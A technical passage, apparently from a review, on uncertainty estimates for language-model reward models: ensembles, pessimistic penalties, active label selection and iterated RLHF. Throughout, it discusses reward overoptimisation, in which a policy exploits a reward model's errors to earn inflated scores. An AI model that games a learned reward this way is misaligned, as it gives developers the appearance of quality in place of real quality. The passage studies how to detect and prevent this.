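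Liu, Lu and Sun then used the lower end of each reward's interval for best-of-$n$ sampling. This raised the gold score in 17 of 20 comparisons, which covered four versions of the method and five values of $n$. The gains were small. With 128 draws, the basic version's gold score rose from 244 to 250. Both sides of each comparison used the same reward model, so the test supports pessimism about estimation error but doesn't show that modeling the annotators helped.

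### Caution or a bias against contested answers

Penalizing reward variance that comes from disagreement between raters has a different justification from MOPO's pessimism, though the two can look similar. MOPO's penalty covers possible model error and shrinks as data accumulate, while a penalty on disagreement remains even when the reward model predicts exactly how every rater would score a response.

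Dorka defends such a penalty by arguing that a chatbot's occasional terrible answers can do more damage than its average quality suggests. He scores responses by the average of $-e^{-\lambda r}$ over the predicted distribution. This ranks responses in the same order as Hahami and colleagues' pessimistic formula with $\beta=1/\lambda$, but here the distribution describes people's opinions instead of uncertainty about the truth. With ratings from 0 to 1 and $\lambda=5$, a response that half of the raters score 0 and half score 1 counts the same as one that everybody scores 0.14. Dorka's policy trained on this utility had higher predicted low quantiles than a policy trained on the mean, and about the same average reward. He measured these results with the same reward model that supplied the training signal, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have found fewer answers terrible.

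The jailbreak results are a better argument for caution. If annotators prefer an answer in some comparisons because it is helpful and reject it in others because it is dangerous, it should probably get a low score, since the harm may be much larger than the benefit. A developer who can't tell which labels concern safety can reasonably treat disagreement between labels as a warning.

In the Pell Grant example, even if DPL learned the correct mean of 0.92 and standard deviation of 2.04, its 1st percentile would be −3.8, and the chatbot would leave the paragraph out, although no user loses more than 0.1. The large variance comes from students who benefit enormously, but a Gaussian is symmetric, so it also implies large losses that no user has. Even a model that represented the two groups exactly would have a 1st percentile of −0.1, which is below the score of 0 for saying nothing, so the chatbot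 would still leave the paragraph out. Aversion to disagreement would thus reinforce the majority's preference at the expense of the people who most need the information.

The same penalty would discourage a long explanation that experts like and beginners don't, or a direct answer to a politically divisive question. In such cases the reward model may need another input rather than more data. If its inputs included the student's income, much of the apparent noise would become predictable, and the chatbot could mention the grant to students who need it. If a prompt is ambiguous, the chatbot could ask what the user meant.

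Developers would therefore do better to decide separately how pessimistic to be about the average reward and how much weight to give people who strongly dislike an answer. Pessimism protects against an optimizer that exploits errors, and the penalty should fade as evidence accumulates. The weight given to strong dislike depends on values, and the right choice for instructions on handling a dangerous chemical may be wrong for a poem. To separate the two, developers need ratings or repeated labels from identifiable annotators, because they can't tell from a single anonymous choice between two responses whether a low score reflects missing evidence or a real difference of opinion.

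## Whether disagreement finds the errors that optimization exploits

An uncertainty penalty protects a policy only if it is large where the learned model is badly wrong. An estimate that leaves out the noise between annotators can still be too small there, for example because all the ensemble's members share the worst errors. Researchers can check this by comparing the estimated uncertainty with the real error, case by case. In robotics this is fairly easy, because a simulator supplies the true next state. For reward models, the real error depends on what people would prefer, so there is less evidence, and most of it concerns unoptimized responses.

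### Penalties and real errors in dynamics models

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared six penalties on simulated robots in two tests. In the first, they trained an ensemble on a recorded dataset and had it predict transitions from other datasets, which different policies had collected. In the second, which came closer to real exploitation, they trained policies inside the learned model without any penalty and picked the five whose predicted returns most exceeded their real ones. They then loaded the states and actions from these policies' rollouts in the learned model into the true simulator to see what would really have happened next.

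The table gives the Spearman rank correlation between each penalty and the squared prediction error. The correlation is 1 if the penalty ranks transitions in the same order as their errors, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

| Penalty | Half-cheetah, other data | Half-cheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other data | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
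| Largest gap between two members (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| KL divergence from the other members (M2AC) | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The ensemble standard deviation here is the square root of the total variance, so it includes the members' noise estimates as well as their disagreement. MOReL's penalty uses only disagreement and did nearly as well. M2AC's penalty was almost useless in this test, although M2AC itself had worked well. Lu and colleagues point out that it was designed for robots that are still collecting data and have much less of it.

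On hopper, the best penalty tracked error as well for the exploiting policies as for ordinary data. On half-cheetah, the correlation fell from 0.82 for ordinary data to 0.61 for the exploiting policies, so the penalty was less reliable in the cases that matter most. It might be even less reliable in normal use, because these policies were trained without a penalty. Training with one steers a policy towards actions with high predicted reward and a low penalty, including any whose penalty is wrongly low.

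Lu and colleagues also found that errors along a rollout came in spikes, after which the simulation often returned to realistic states. They therefore tested how well the penalties identified the largest errors. When a transition with one of the worst 1% of errors was compared with an ordinary transition, the ensemble standard deviation was higher for the worse one 93% of the time. But averaged over detection thresholds, only about a quarter of the flagged transitions were among the worst 1%. Random flagging would have been right 1% of the time, so the signal is useful, but a penalty based on it also discourages many harmless actions.

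### Ensemble size and penalty strength

Adding ensemble members did not reliably improve the estimate and sometimes lowered the correlation. The best number of members depended on the robot, the data and the penalty. Adding members also changed the size of any penalty that takes a maximum over the ensemble, because a larger ensemble is more likely to contain an extreme value. A penalty weight that suits five members may therefore be wrong for ten.

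Lu and colleagues then searched automatically for the best settings on each of the 12 standard locomotion datasets. The selected settings ranged from 6 to 13 ensemble members, 5 to 47 rollout steps, and penalty weights of 0.2 to 39. They raised the average score to 65, from 34 in the authors' own run of MOPO. A single setting for all the datasets, with 20-step rollouts and an automatically adjusted weight, scored 49. Some of these gains may come from keeping the policy away from states with untrained values, an effect that Sims and colleagues identified later. This effect doesn't influence the correlations, which compare the penalty directly with the true error.

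The choice between the standard deviation and the variance mattered too, although squaring a penalty doesn't change the order in which it ranks transitions. The variance never performed well on hopper but brought large gains on half-cheetah. The penalty therefore has to grow at the right rate as the errors get larger, in addition to identifying them. Lu and colleagues could tune that rate in a simulator, but a developer training a language model would need human judgments of many finished policies to do so.

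### An early test on reward models

The corresponding experiment for reward models had much worse results. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained ensembles to judge summaries of Reddit posts. Each member started as the same pretrained language model with its own randomly initialized final layer. For each member, they randomly gave every comparison a weight of 2 or 0, so each member trained on a different half of the data.

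They first used the ensemble for active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples people should label. If disagreement marks what a reward model has yet to learn, labels for the most disputed pairs should teach it more than labels for random ones. At each step, the learner drew 16 comparisons from a pool of about 93,000, chose one and received the human label, until it had 4,096 labels. Gleave and Irving tried three ways of choosing:

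- the comparison whose predicted outcome was closest to 50%
- the comparison on which the members' predicted probabilities varied most
- the comparison with the highest reward according to one randomly chosen member

None of the methods did significantly better than choosing at random on either Reddit posts or news articles. The first method has an obvious weakness, because a prediction near 50% may only mean that people are split. The second was supposed to avoid this problem. A similar method had helped on about three quarters of the robotics and Atari tasks in an earlier study by other researchers.

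The failure could have had other causes. For example, if the comparisons were all about equally informative, no method of choosing among them could have helped. Gleave and Irving therefore tested the uncertainty estimate directly. They trained one reward model on all the human data, treated its predicted probabilities as the truth, and sampled new labels from them. They then trained an ensemble on some of these artificial labels. Because they knew the true probabilities, they could calculate the ensemble's error on every comparison and correlate it with the disagreement among its members.

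The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three ensemble members and at most 0.36 with 42, which corresponds to about 13% of the variance. Larger reward models helped a little, and giving members different data made no significant difference. The arbitrary constants in reward scores can't explain the weak result, because Gleave and Irving measured disagreement about probabilities, which depend only on differences between scores. The ensemble's average predictions were still well calibrated, so summaries given a 70% chance of winning won about 70% of the time. An ensemble can be well calibrated on average even if its disagreement barely indicates which individual predictions are wrong.

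Part of the gap between 0.36 and the 0.8 from robotics may come from the test cases. Suppose an estimate gives the exact standard deviation of every error. If half the cases have a standard deviation of 1 and the other half 2, a case from the second half has a larger error than one from the first only 70% of the time. With standard deviations of 1 and 10, the figure is 94%. A perfect estimate therefore looks much better when errors vary widely in size, as they probably did in Lu and colleagues' data, which ranged from random to expert behavior. The summaries in Gleave and Irving's test were more alike.

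The correlation with what careful readers want could, however, be lower than 0.36. The reward model used as ground truth had learned from the same annotators as the ensemble and probably had similar biases. If both overrated long summaries, the test did not count that as an error.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning saves data by staying close to that model, but this also limits how much the members can differ. Gleave and Irving suggested pretraining several models, which Eisenstein and colleagues later found helped but did not fully solve the problem. Gleave and Irving also thought an ensemble of thousands of members, or a method that approximates one with less compute, might be enough.

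This was an early result on one narrow task, with reward models of at most 1.3 billion parameters. Zhai and colleagues have since obtained a more informative signal by forcing ensemble members to differ, and later studies report that other uncertainty estimates do reduce the number of labels needed. Any particular estimate still needs to be tested against real errors before it is used as a penalty.

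### A broader benchmark in 2026

*RewardUQ*, from February 2026, compares four ways of estimating uncertainty on much larger models. Two keep the language model fixed and add either an ensemble of small heads or a Bayesian linear head. The other two fine-tune the language model, one with an ensemble of LoRA adapters and the other with dropout. The base models are general Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models already trained on about 26 million comparisons. *RewardUQ* trains each method on three datasets, of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tests the results on RewardBench.

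Each method gives every response an interval of plausible rewards. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. The main score rewards confidence in correct predictions and punishes it in wrong ones:

$$\text{score}=\frac{C_T}{T+0.2F}-\frac{C_F}{F+0.2T}$$

Here $T$ and $F$ are the numbers of true and false predictions, and $C_T$ and $C_F$ are how many of each are confident. Suppose a reward model ranks 800 of 1,000 pairs correctly. If it is confident about 600 of those and 50 of the 200 it ranks incorrectly, it scores 0.58. If it is confident about all 1,000, it scores 0.40.

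The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of small heads scored higher on one of the three training sets. The base model's size and earlier training mattered more than the choice of method. Both methods that leave the language model fixed did much better on Skywork models than on general ones, since they can only use what the model already represents. The score improved less and less as models got larger, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

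All four methods appeared well calibrated. In detailed tests on two Qwen3 models, the average calibration error was below 0.1 for the predicted probabilities and below 0.01 for their upper and lower bounds. But uninformative predictions can also have low calibration error. The error for the bounds counts only cases in which the observed frequency falls outside them, so bounds of 0 and 100% on every pair would have zero error. The test also includes each pair in both orders, so always predicting 50% would give perfectly calibrated probabilities. The benchmark therefore needs a separate score for useful confidence.

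The larger limitation is that RewardBench consists of fixed responses, none of which a policy had optimized against the tested reward models. The researchers left out policy training to study the uncertainty estimates without the complications of reinforcement learning. But optimization changes which responses matter, so an estimate can score well on the benchmark and still miss reward errors on the responses a policy eventually produces.

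### Distance instead of disagreement

Ensemble members can agree on a wrong trend far from their training data. A distance-aware uncertainty estimate, like the one from PILCO's Gaussian process, rises as a response gets farther from the training examples, even where ensemble members would agree.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, built this property into a language model. Their preference model reads both responses together and predicts the difference in reward, so it has no arbitrary constant for each prompt. Its last layer approximates a Gaussian process with the same kind of similarity function as PILCO's. The output is

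$$p=\frac{g}{u},\qquad u=\sqrt{1+\lambda\,\phi^\top\Sigma\,\phi}$$

where $g$ is the unadjusted difference, $\phi$ contains the features of the pair, and $\lambda$ is a scaling factor. The matrix $\Sigma$ plays the same role as $H^{-1}$ in the Bayesian linear head. The uncertainty $u$ is close to 1 near the training pairs and larger elsewhere. If $g$ is 3, the predicted chance of winning is 95% when $u$ is 1 and 82% when $u$ is 2. Dividing by $u$ makes the prediction more modest but can't change which response ranks higher.

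Xu and colleagues therefore use the uncertainty to decide when to consult a stronger judge. They trained the preference model on fewer than 7,000 pairs and sent the most uncertain test pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons before it answers. The table shows the percentage of correct choices on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a harder test in which judging by style often leads to the wrong answer.

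| Pairs sent to the judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3 | 68.0 |
| Most uncertain, about 10% | 89.2 | 71.6 |
| Random, same number | 87.5 | 70.0 |
| Most uncertain, about 43% | 91.6 | 81.9 |
| Random, same number | 89.1 | 77.1 |
| All | 92.3 | 88.1 |

The uncertain pairs were clearly the ones where the preference model needed help. Much of the gain on RM-Bench came from mathematics and programming, where the preference model was weak and the judge was very strong. The uncertainty estimate may therefore have mainly detected unfamiliar subjects, which is easier than detecting a bad answer to a familiar kind of question.

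The method also helped slightly during policy training. When the judge received the most uncertain 18% of pairs, the final policy won 29.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, compared with 28.5% for random pairs and 28.1% with no judge. On another benchmark, whether uncertain or random pairs gave the better result depended on the threshold. The policy's outputs may also have been too ordinary to test the method well. At one threshold, over 42% of benchmark pairs counted as uncertain, but only 9% of pairs of policy outputs did. Either the policy stayed close to familiar responses during this short training run, or the uncertainty estimate missed the unfamiliar ones.

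Distance from the training data is also an imperfect warning of error, because a reward model can score an unusual response correctly. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the better penalties tracked the dynamics model's errors more closely than they tracked distance from the recorded data, and the model was sometimes accurate far from that data. They suggest that these unfamiliar but accurately predicted transitions may partly explain why model-based methods succeed. A strict penalty on distance would discourage such transitions, and in language-model training it would discourage unusually good answers along with unusually bad ones.

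The result also depends on how the method measures distance. *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) derives its measure from the learned dynamics model and uses it in place of MOPO's penalty. Methods for reward models usually measure distance between embeddings, and neural networks sometimes give very different inputs nearly the same embedding, so an unusual response can appear close to the training data. AdvPO uses only the last layer, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that earlier layers might give a more accurate estimate. Those layers may preserve differences between inputs that the last layer loses.

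The choice of comparison group also matters. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) introduces a penalty on the distance between a new response's features and those of the starting policy's responses, scaled by how much those features vary across the starting policy's responses. A small distance means that the starting policy often writes such responses, but annotators may never have compared them with anything, so the reward model may still have little evidence about their quality.

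### Uncertainty and true quality in one training run

The most important question is how uncertainty and true quality change together while a policy trains. Coste and colleagues saw disagreement between ensemble members rise during PPO, which is encouraging, but a rising average doesn't show that the members disagree most about the worst responses.

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) recorded disagreement and true performance in the same runs. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter policy with DPO at three values of the KL coefficient $\beta$, where a higher value should keep the policy closer to its starting point. They then trained each version further to raise the average score of three small reward models, and measured true performance as the share of school mathematics problems answered correctly. Their damage index sums how far the learned reward, relative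 to its starting value, exceeds the true reward.

| $\beta$ in DPO | Damage index | Average disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

More cautious offline training was thus associated with more damage later. Sahoo and colleagues argue that caution makes the policy's responses less varied, and that the reward models disagree more about such responses, which the policy then exploits faster.

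The evidence for this is weak. With only three settings, a perfect rank correlation in this direction would occur by chance one time in six, so the paper's result is not statistically significant. $\beta$ also affected the strength of the KL penalty in the later stage, so the settings differed in more than their offline training.

The index is hard to interpret. The gap between learned and true reward was negative for most of the training, so true reward had grown more than learned reward, relative to their starting values. This is the opposite of reward hacking, and the index excludes it by counting only positive gaps. In the run with the lowest $\beta$, the gap fell to about −3 million, probably because accuracy started at zero. The formula divides by the starting value plus a constant of about $10^{-7}$, so any correct answers later in the run would then count as an enormous improvement.

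The proposed explanation fails as well. The three policies' entropies, which measure the variety of their responses, were almost identical at 0.81 to 0.82, and the most cautious policy gained entropy in the later stage. The theoretical argument also gets the direction of $\beta$'s effect on entropy wrong. If the starting policy writes two responses equally often and their rewards are 1 and 0, the exact solution has an entropy of 0.23 bits at $\beta=0.31$ and 0.97 bits at $\beta=2.38$. Entropy also rises with $\beta$ in the derivation in the paper's own appendix.

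The most cautious policy's responses were slightly closer to the reward models' training data than the other policies' responses, yet the ensemble members disagreed about them more. Distance from the training data and disagreement may therefore lead to different conclusions about the same policy's risk. The paper describes the correlation between disagreement and damage within each run only as "moderate", "higher" and "highest", which isn't enough to determine which measure is more reliable.

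### An experiment that would decide the matter

The decisive test would compare the ensemble's disagreement with its error, measured using fresh human labels, at successive stages of optimization. Researchers would train an ensemble on ordinary comparisons, then train a policy against its average score with a weak KL penalty and no uncertainty penalty. They would save the policy at perhaps six points, continuing well past the point where quality usually starts to fall. For each saved policy, people would compare its responses to new prompts with the starting policy's responses and choose the better one. The error on a pair is the difference between the ensemble's predicted win rate for the saved policy's response and the rate at which people choose that response.

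With 500 pairs at each stage and ten labels per pair, the study would need 30,000 labels, about a third as many as the training set that Gleave and Irving used. The researchers could then compare the fifth of pairs with the most disagreement to the fifth with the least. If errors are typically about 20 percentage points, the difference between the two groups' average errors would have a standard error of about 4 points, small enough to detect a difference that would make disagreement a useful warning.

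Researchers would have to compare disagreement with error within each stage of training. Suppose the ensemble members' disagreement is 0.5 for every early response and 1.5 for every late one, while the share of overrated responses rises from 5% to 50%. Disagreement and error would be strongly correlated over the whole run. But a penalty on disagreement would be the same for every late response, whether people like it or not, so it could at most slow the policy's movement, as a KL penalty already does.

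Human labels are noisy too, and Afrin and Shihab show that noise in the reference looks exactly like an error that all the reward models share. They propose using two independent references. Here, five annotators could form one panel and five others a second. Let $\hat m$ be the ensemble's predicted win rate, $m$ the true one, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ the rates that the panels give. If the panels' random errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's error, then

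$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat m-m_1,\;\hat m-m_2)=\operatorname{Var}(\hat m-m)$$

For evenly split pairs, five labels add a variance of 0.05. If the ensemble's real error has a variance of 0.04, the estimate from a single panel would average 0.09, while the estimate from the two panels together would average 0.04. The annotators would need enough time to read carefully, because a habit that both panels share, such as choosing the longer answer, would still be counted as correct. Language models couldn't easily replace the annotators. When Afrin and Shihab compared two learned judges from different model families, their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

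With little extra work, the same labels could test other estimates, including distance-aware uncertainty, AdvPO's last-layer estimate and the conformal intervals of Pan, Yang and colleagues. The researchers would then repeat the run with the most promising estimate as a penalty, because optimization can exploit errors in the penalty as well as in the reward. If the estimate still assigns more uncertainty to overrated responses than to good ones late in this second run, developers have good reason to use it. If it doesn't, a larger penalty won't remove the overrated responses, and developers will need new human labels on the policy's latest responses.

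## Rollouts and fresh data in language model training

When a robot acts on a wrong prediction, its sensors record what really happened, but an overrated response from a language model goes unnoticed until someone pays for a judgment. An error can also spread further in robot simulation, where a robot may take hundreds of steps, than in language model training, where a reward model usually scores a response once.

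### How an error grows along a rollout

Suppose a dynamics model adds 1 centimeter of error to a robot's predicted position at every step, always in the same direction. The total error depends on the robot's physics. The existing error might shrink by 10% per step in a heavily damped machine, but grow by 10% per step in a machine balancing a pole.

| Existing error at each step | After 1 step | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
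|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks by 10% | 1 cm | 6.5 cm | 9.9 cm |
| Stays the same | 1 cm | 10 cm | 50 cm |
| Grows by 10% | 1 cm | 16 cm | 11.6 m |

The return suffers further because it adds up the rewards of all these steps. In the bound that Frauenknecht and colleagues use, the possible gap between simulated and real return is

$$C\;\propto\;\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\sum_{k=0}^{t}D_k$$

where $D_k$ is the largest mismatch between the model and the real dynamics in the region where the policy uses the model at step $k$. If the mismatch is always $D$ and there is no discounting, the double sum is $D$ for one step, $55D$ for 10 steps and $5{,}050D$ for 100.

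Prediction errors do not accumulate as a language model writes a response, because each new word is added to the text and no network has to predict the result. The reward model scores exactly what the policy wrote, so the only error is in that score. Shorter rollouts, trajectory sampling and Infoprop are therefore no help here, since they address accumulated error. Penalties and confidence sets still apply because they deal with errors in a single prediction.

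### Where language models do face a long horizon

Some reward models score each step of a solution instead of the finished answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes an early version, used to train policies for simulated robots and Atari games. People compared clips of one to two seconds, and the reward model scored each timestep so that the clips' total scores predicted which one people preferred.

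When training adds up the scores of the steps, it adds up their errors too. Suppose a solution has 100 steps and each score has an uncertainty of 0.1. As with PILCO's simulated steps, the uncertainty of the total is 1 if the errors are independent and 10 if they all have the same cause, such as overrating steps that begin with "therefore". A MOPO-style penalty of 0.1 per step comes to 10 in both cases, so with independent errors it would be ten times too large and would needlessly discourage long solutions. A better method is to add up each ensemble member's scores separately and then compare the totals. PETS does something similar when it keeps a particle with the same ensemble member for a whole rollout.

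Agents that act over many turns, for example by searching the web or running programs, have longer horizons still. If they use real tools during training, the tools supply the next state and there is no dynamics model to exploit. But an early action is hard to judge when its consequences appear much later. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on single responses. They left multi-turn dialogue and agents to future work, and suggest adding a value model that predicts the rewards still to come. This could cause the same failure that Sims and colleagues found in robotics. If developers cut conversations short and use the value model to estimate the remaining rewards, training may never correct the estimates for the last turns.

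The closest match to robotics is an agent that trains against a learned simulator of a user or a tool, because the simulator is a dynamics model. If each simulated reply has a 98% chance of being realistic, a 20-turn conversation has a 67% chance of staying realistic throughout, and a 50-turn conversation has a 36% chance. MBPO's remedy would work here in principle. The agent would start from a recorded conversation and simulate only the next three turns, which would have a 94% chance of all being realistic.

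Measuring uncertainty would take more work. Two simulators may word the same complaint differently, so developers can't subtract one prediction from the other as they would with positions. They could instead compare the probabilities that the simulators assign to the same reply. Infoprop's formulas assume Gaussian predictions of numerical states and would need a new derivation for text. The problem Infoprop solves would still arise, because switching between simulators at random could produce simulated users who are more erratic than real ones.

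### Free labels and paid labels

A robot that records its state 50 times a second collects 30,000 transitions in ten minutes, and each one includes the next state that the dynamics model is trained to predict. Preference labels take far longer to collect. Contractors in Christiano and colleagues' study needed three to five seconds to compare two video clips. Gleave and Irving assume five minutes for each comparison of summaries, so 30,000 comparisons would take 2,500 hours.

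A robot soon tries any action that its model overrates, so it also collects data where they are most useful. A language model can write an overrated response thousands of times during training without correction, because its only feedback is the mistaken score. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons during training improved performance and stopped the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

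### Choosing which comparisons to buy

If labels are expensive, developers can use uncertainty to decide which ones to buy. In the earlier example of a Bayesian linear head, the comparisons had measured the first feature well ($H=101$) and the second not at all ($H=1$). One more comparison between responses with nearly equal rewards adds 0.25 to $H$ for the feature on which they differ. This reduces the variance of that feature's weight by about 0.25% if it is the first feature and by 20% if it is the second. *RewardUQ* lists a 2025 method by Das and colleagues among those that use this kind of head to choose comparisons.

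Christiano and colleagues used an ensemble instead. They drew many pairs of clips, had each member predict which clip a person would prefer, and asked people about the pairs on which the predictions varied most. They called this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it made the results worse. Gleave and Irving found that a similar method did no better than random choice on summaries.

The results improved with a different design. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, used an epistemic neural network, a reward model with an extra input that selects one of many plausible reward functions. Theirs consisted of ten small networks on top of Gemini Nano, a small Google language model. For each prompt, Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses, and the researchers tried several ways to choose two of them for comparison:

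- Passive selection takes two responses at random.
- Boltzmann exploration favors responses with high scores from a single reward model and ignores uncertainty.
- Infomax takes the pair on which the ten networks disagree most about the likely choice.
- Double Thompson sampling picks one network at random and takes its favorite response, then does the same with other random picks until it finds a different favorite.

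Double Thompson sampling did best. With about 3,000 labels, it matched the performance that passive selection reached with 30,000. Infomax did well early on but later fell far behind, probably because it also requests labels for responses that are uncertain but clearly bad. Double Thompson sampling compares a response only if at least one network scores it highest, unless the networks keep agreeing, in which case it falls back on a random choice.

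The researchers also checked the uncertainty estimates directly. The epistemic network was no better than a single reward model at predicting individual labels, but much better at predicting several labels jointly. To predict labels jointly with accuracy, a model has to represent how its errors on different comparisons are related.

In this study, the language model never changed. Asghari and colleagues instead updated both the reward model and a 9-billion-parameter policy after every 64 labels. Their reward model has 100 extra ensemble members, each of which adds a fixed random network to a trained one. The trained network learns to cancel out the random one where there are data. Elsewhere the random parts remain, so the members keep disagreeing. Together, the extra members increase the number of parameters by less than 5%.

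For each prompt, the policy generates 16 responses, and the algorithm requests a label for the pair with the greatest variance in predicted preference. One prompt asked for the sentiment of a comment about drinking water. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." This selection method is essentially the infomax rule that had done poorly before. It may work better here because the policy keeps improving, so fewer of the 16 responses are very poor.

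With fewer than 20,000 labels, this algorithm matched a standard method that used 200,000 labels on the starting policy's responses. The algorithm also collects labels during training and uses a modified policy update, so the tenfold reduction in labels isn't due to uncertainty alone. The researchers predict a 1,000-fold reduction at one million labels, but this prediction extrapolates the standard method's curve from 200,000 labels to a billion.

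Both studies used a larger reward model, trained on human preferences, in place of human raters. This model chose between responses according to the Bradley–Terry formula and then judged the final policies. The savings therefore show how quickly an algorithm learns the preferences of a consistent simulated rater. They could be smaller with tired human annotators who judge responses by length or formatting.

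Other recent results are mixed. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) matched or beat ordinary datasets with as little as one sixth of the labels. Two of its methods favor pairs with a large predicted gap in quality. Labeling such a pair may teach the reward model little, since it already predicts the answer, but it gives the policy a clear example of what to imitate and what to avoid. The best labels for estimating rewards are therefore not always the best for training a policy.

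*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested active selection for DPO with labels collected during training. Its method selects prompts on which the policy is uncertain, then filters response pairs by their difference in reward. Random selection was a strong competitor. One reason may be that a capable model's own responses already make informative comparisons. Another may be that a policy is uncertain partly because a prompt can have many good answers, which more labels won't change.

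In *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023) let the algorithm choose the prompts as well as the responses, and prove that its cumulative loss grows at most polynomially in the worst case. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) derives a bound on the number of labels that depends on how hard the particular problem is. It also reports better reward-model accuracy and best-of-$n$ results than earlier selection methods.

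### Asking a stronger judge

A cheaper option is to send only the doubtful pairs of responses to a stronger language model, as Xu and colleagues did with DeepSeek-R1. They selected pairs only by their distance from the training data, because a stronger judge can't settle a disagreement that comes from real differences in taste. They replaced the preference model's predicted difference in reward with a large fixed value if the judge preferred one response, or with zero if it declared a tie.

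The judge also took longer on the uncertain pairs, which suggests that they were harder. Selecting them still gave higher accuracy in about the same total time. On RewardBench, sending the judge the most uncertain 24% of pairs took 540 seconds and gave 90.6% accuracy, while sending a random 43% took 541 seconds and gave 89.1%.

Each verdict affects only one policy update. Xu and colleagues suggest adding the verdicts to the preference model's training data and sending the most uncertain pairs to people. That would make the corrections last. But because language models make many of the same errors, a judge may confirm the mistakes that developers hoped to catch.

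### Optimism for labels, pessimism for training

A policy that people will use should avoid responses whose quality is uncertain. An algorithm that is buying labels should seek some of them out. The following three responses, with invented numbers, show the conflict:

| Response | Estimated reward | Uncertainty | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar answer | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
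| Unusual answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Gibberish | −2.0 | 0.8 | −2.8 | −1.2 |

A pessimistic policy writes the familiar answer, whose low estimate is the highest of the three. An optimistic algorithm requests a label for the unusual answer, which has the highest high estimate and might be the best. An algorithm that selects by uncertainty alone requests a label for the gibberish, because its reward is the most uncertain. Hahami and colleagues derived one formula that subtracts $\sigma^2/2\beta$ from the mean reward, which suits training, and another that adds it, which suits choosing answers to label.

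Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, built a training method that switches between the two with a single sign. It fits a reward function to the comparisons and adds a term for the value that the best policy could achieve under that function. With a positive sign, the method favors reward functions that promise a lot. With a negative sign, it favors those that promise little. After the same substitution that DPO uses, the objective becomes

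$$\min_{\pi}\Big\{\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)+s\,\alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{base}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]\Big\}$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the effect, the base is again a distribution of reference responses, and $s$ is $+1$ for optimism and $-1$ for pessimism. The pessimistic version is Liu and colleagues' imitation loss. The optimistic version pushes the policy away from the reference responses, towards text that annotators have yet to judge. Neither version needs an explicit estimate of uncertainty.

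Optimism can still waste labels, because a comparison measures only the difference between its two responses. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give an example with three responses, one worth 1 and two worth 0. Suppose the reference is the good response. The values of the two bad responses relative to it are uncertain, so an optimistic policy generates both often. If both responses in each comparison come from this policy, annotators mostly compare the bad ones with each other rather than with the good one. With a maximum reward of 1 and $\beta=0.1$, Li and Yan prove that the policy has at least a 16% chance of staying far from the optimum for about 11,000 rounds.

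If the starting policy's responses are poor, always comparing against them provides little information, because the new policy wins nearly every time. Li and Yan propose comparing a response from the latest policy with one from the previous round's policy, so that the standard rises during training. Their guarantee covers a single prompt with a fixed list of possible responses, which is much simpler than real language.

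Developers could use these ideas to combine optimism and pessimism over several rounds. In each round, they would train two policies on all the comparisons so far, a pessimistic one for users and an optimistic one whose responses go only to annotators. The annotators would then compare responses from the two policies, adding to the data for the next round.

The earlier example of jokes and worked examples shows why both policies are useful. The pessimistic policy avoided jokes because few comparisons had included them. Comparisons among that policy's responses would never change this, because none would contain a joke. The optimistic policy would write jokes, since one could be worth as much as 1.8. The new labels would then show whether the pessimistic policy should write them too.

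This kind of exploration is safer for language models than for robots, because a robot with an overconfident model may fall over, while a bad response only takes an annotator time to read. That advantage disappears if the policy is an agent with access to real accounts or websites.

### What repeated retraining fixes

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) measured the effect of fresh labels without active selection. In each of four rounds, the current policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labeled them. The researchers then trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model and optimized a policy against it for 6,000 steps, with almost no KL penalty.

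In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round, this no longer happened. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but using only the latest 1,000 instructions also prevented the collapse. The first reward model had just as many labels as the models trained on only the latest instructions, so the improvement must have come partly from having labels on the newer policy's responses.

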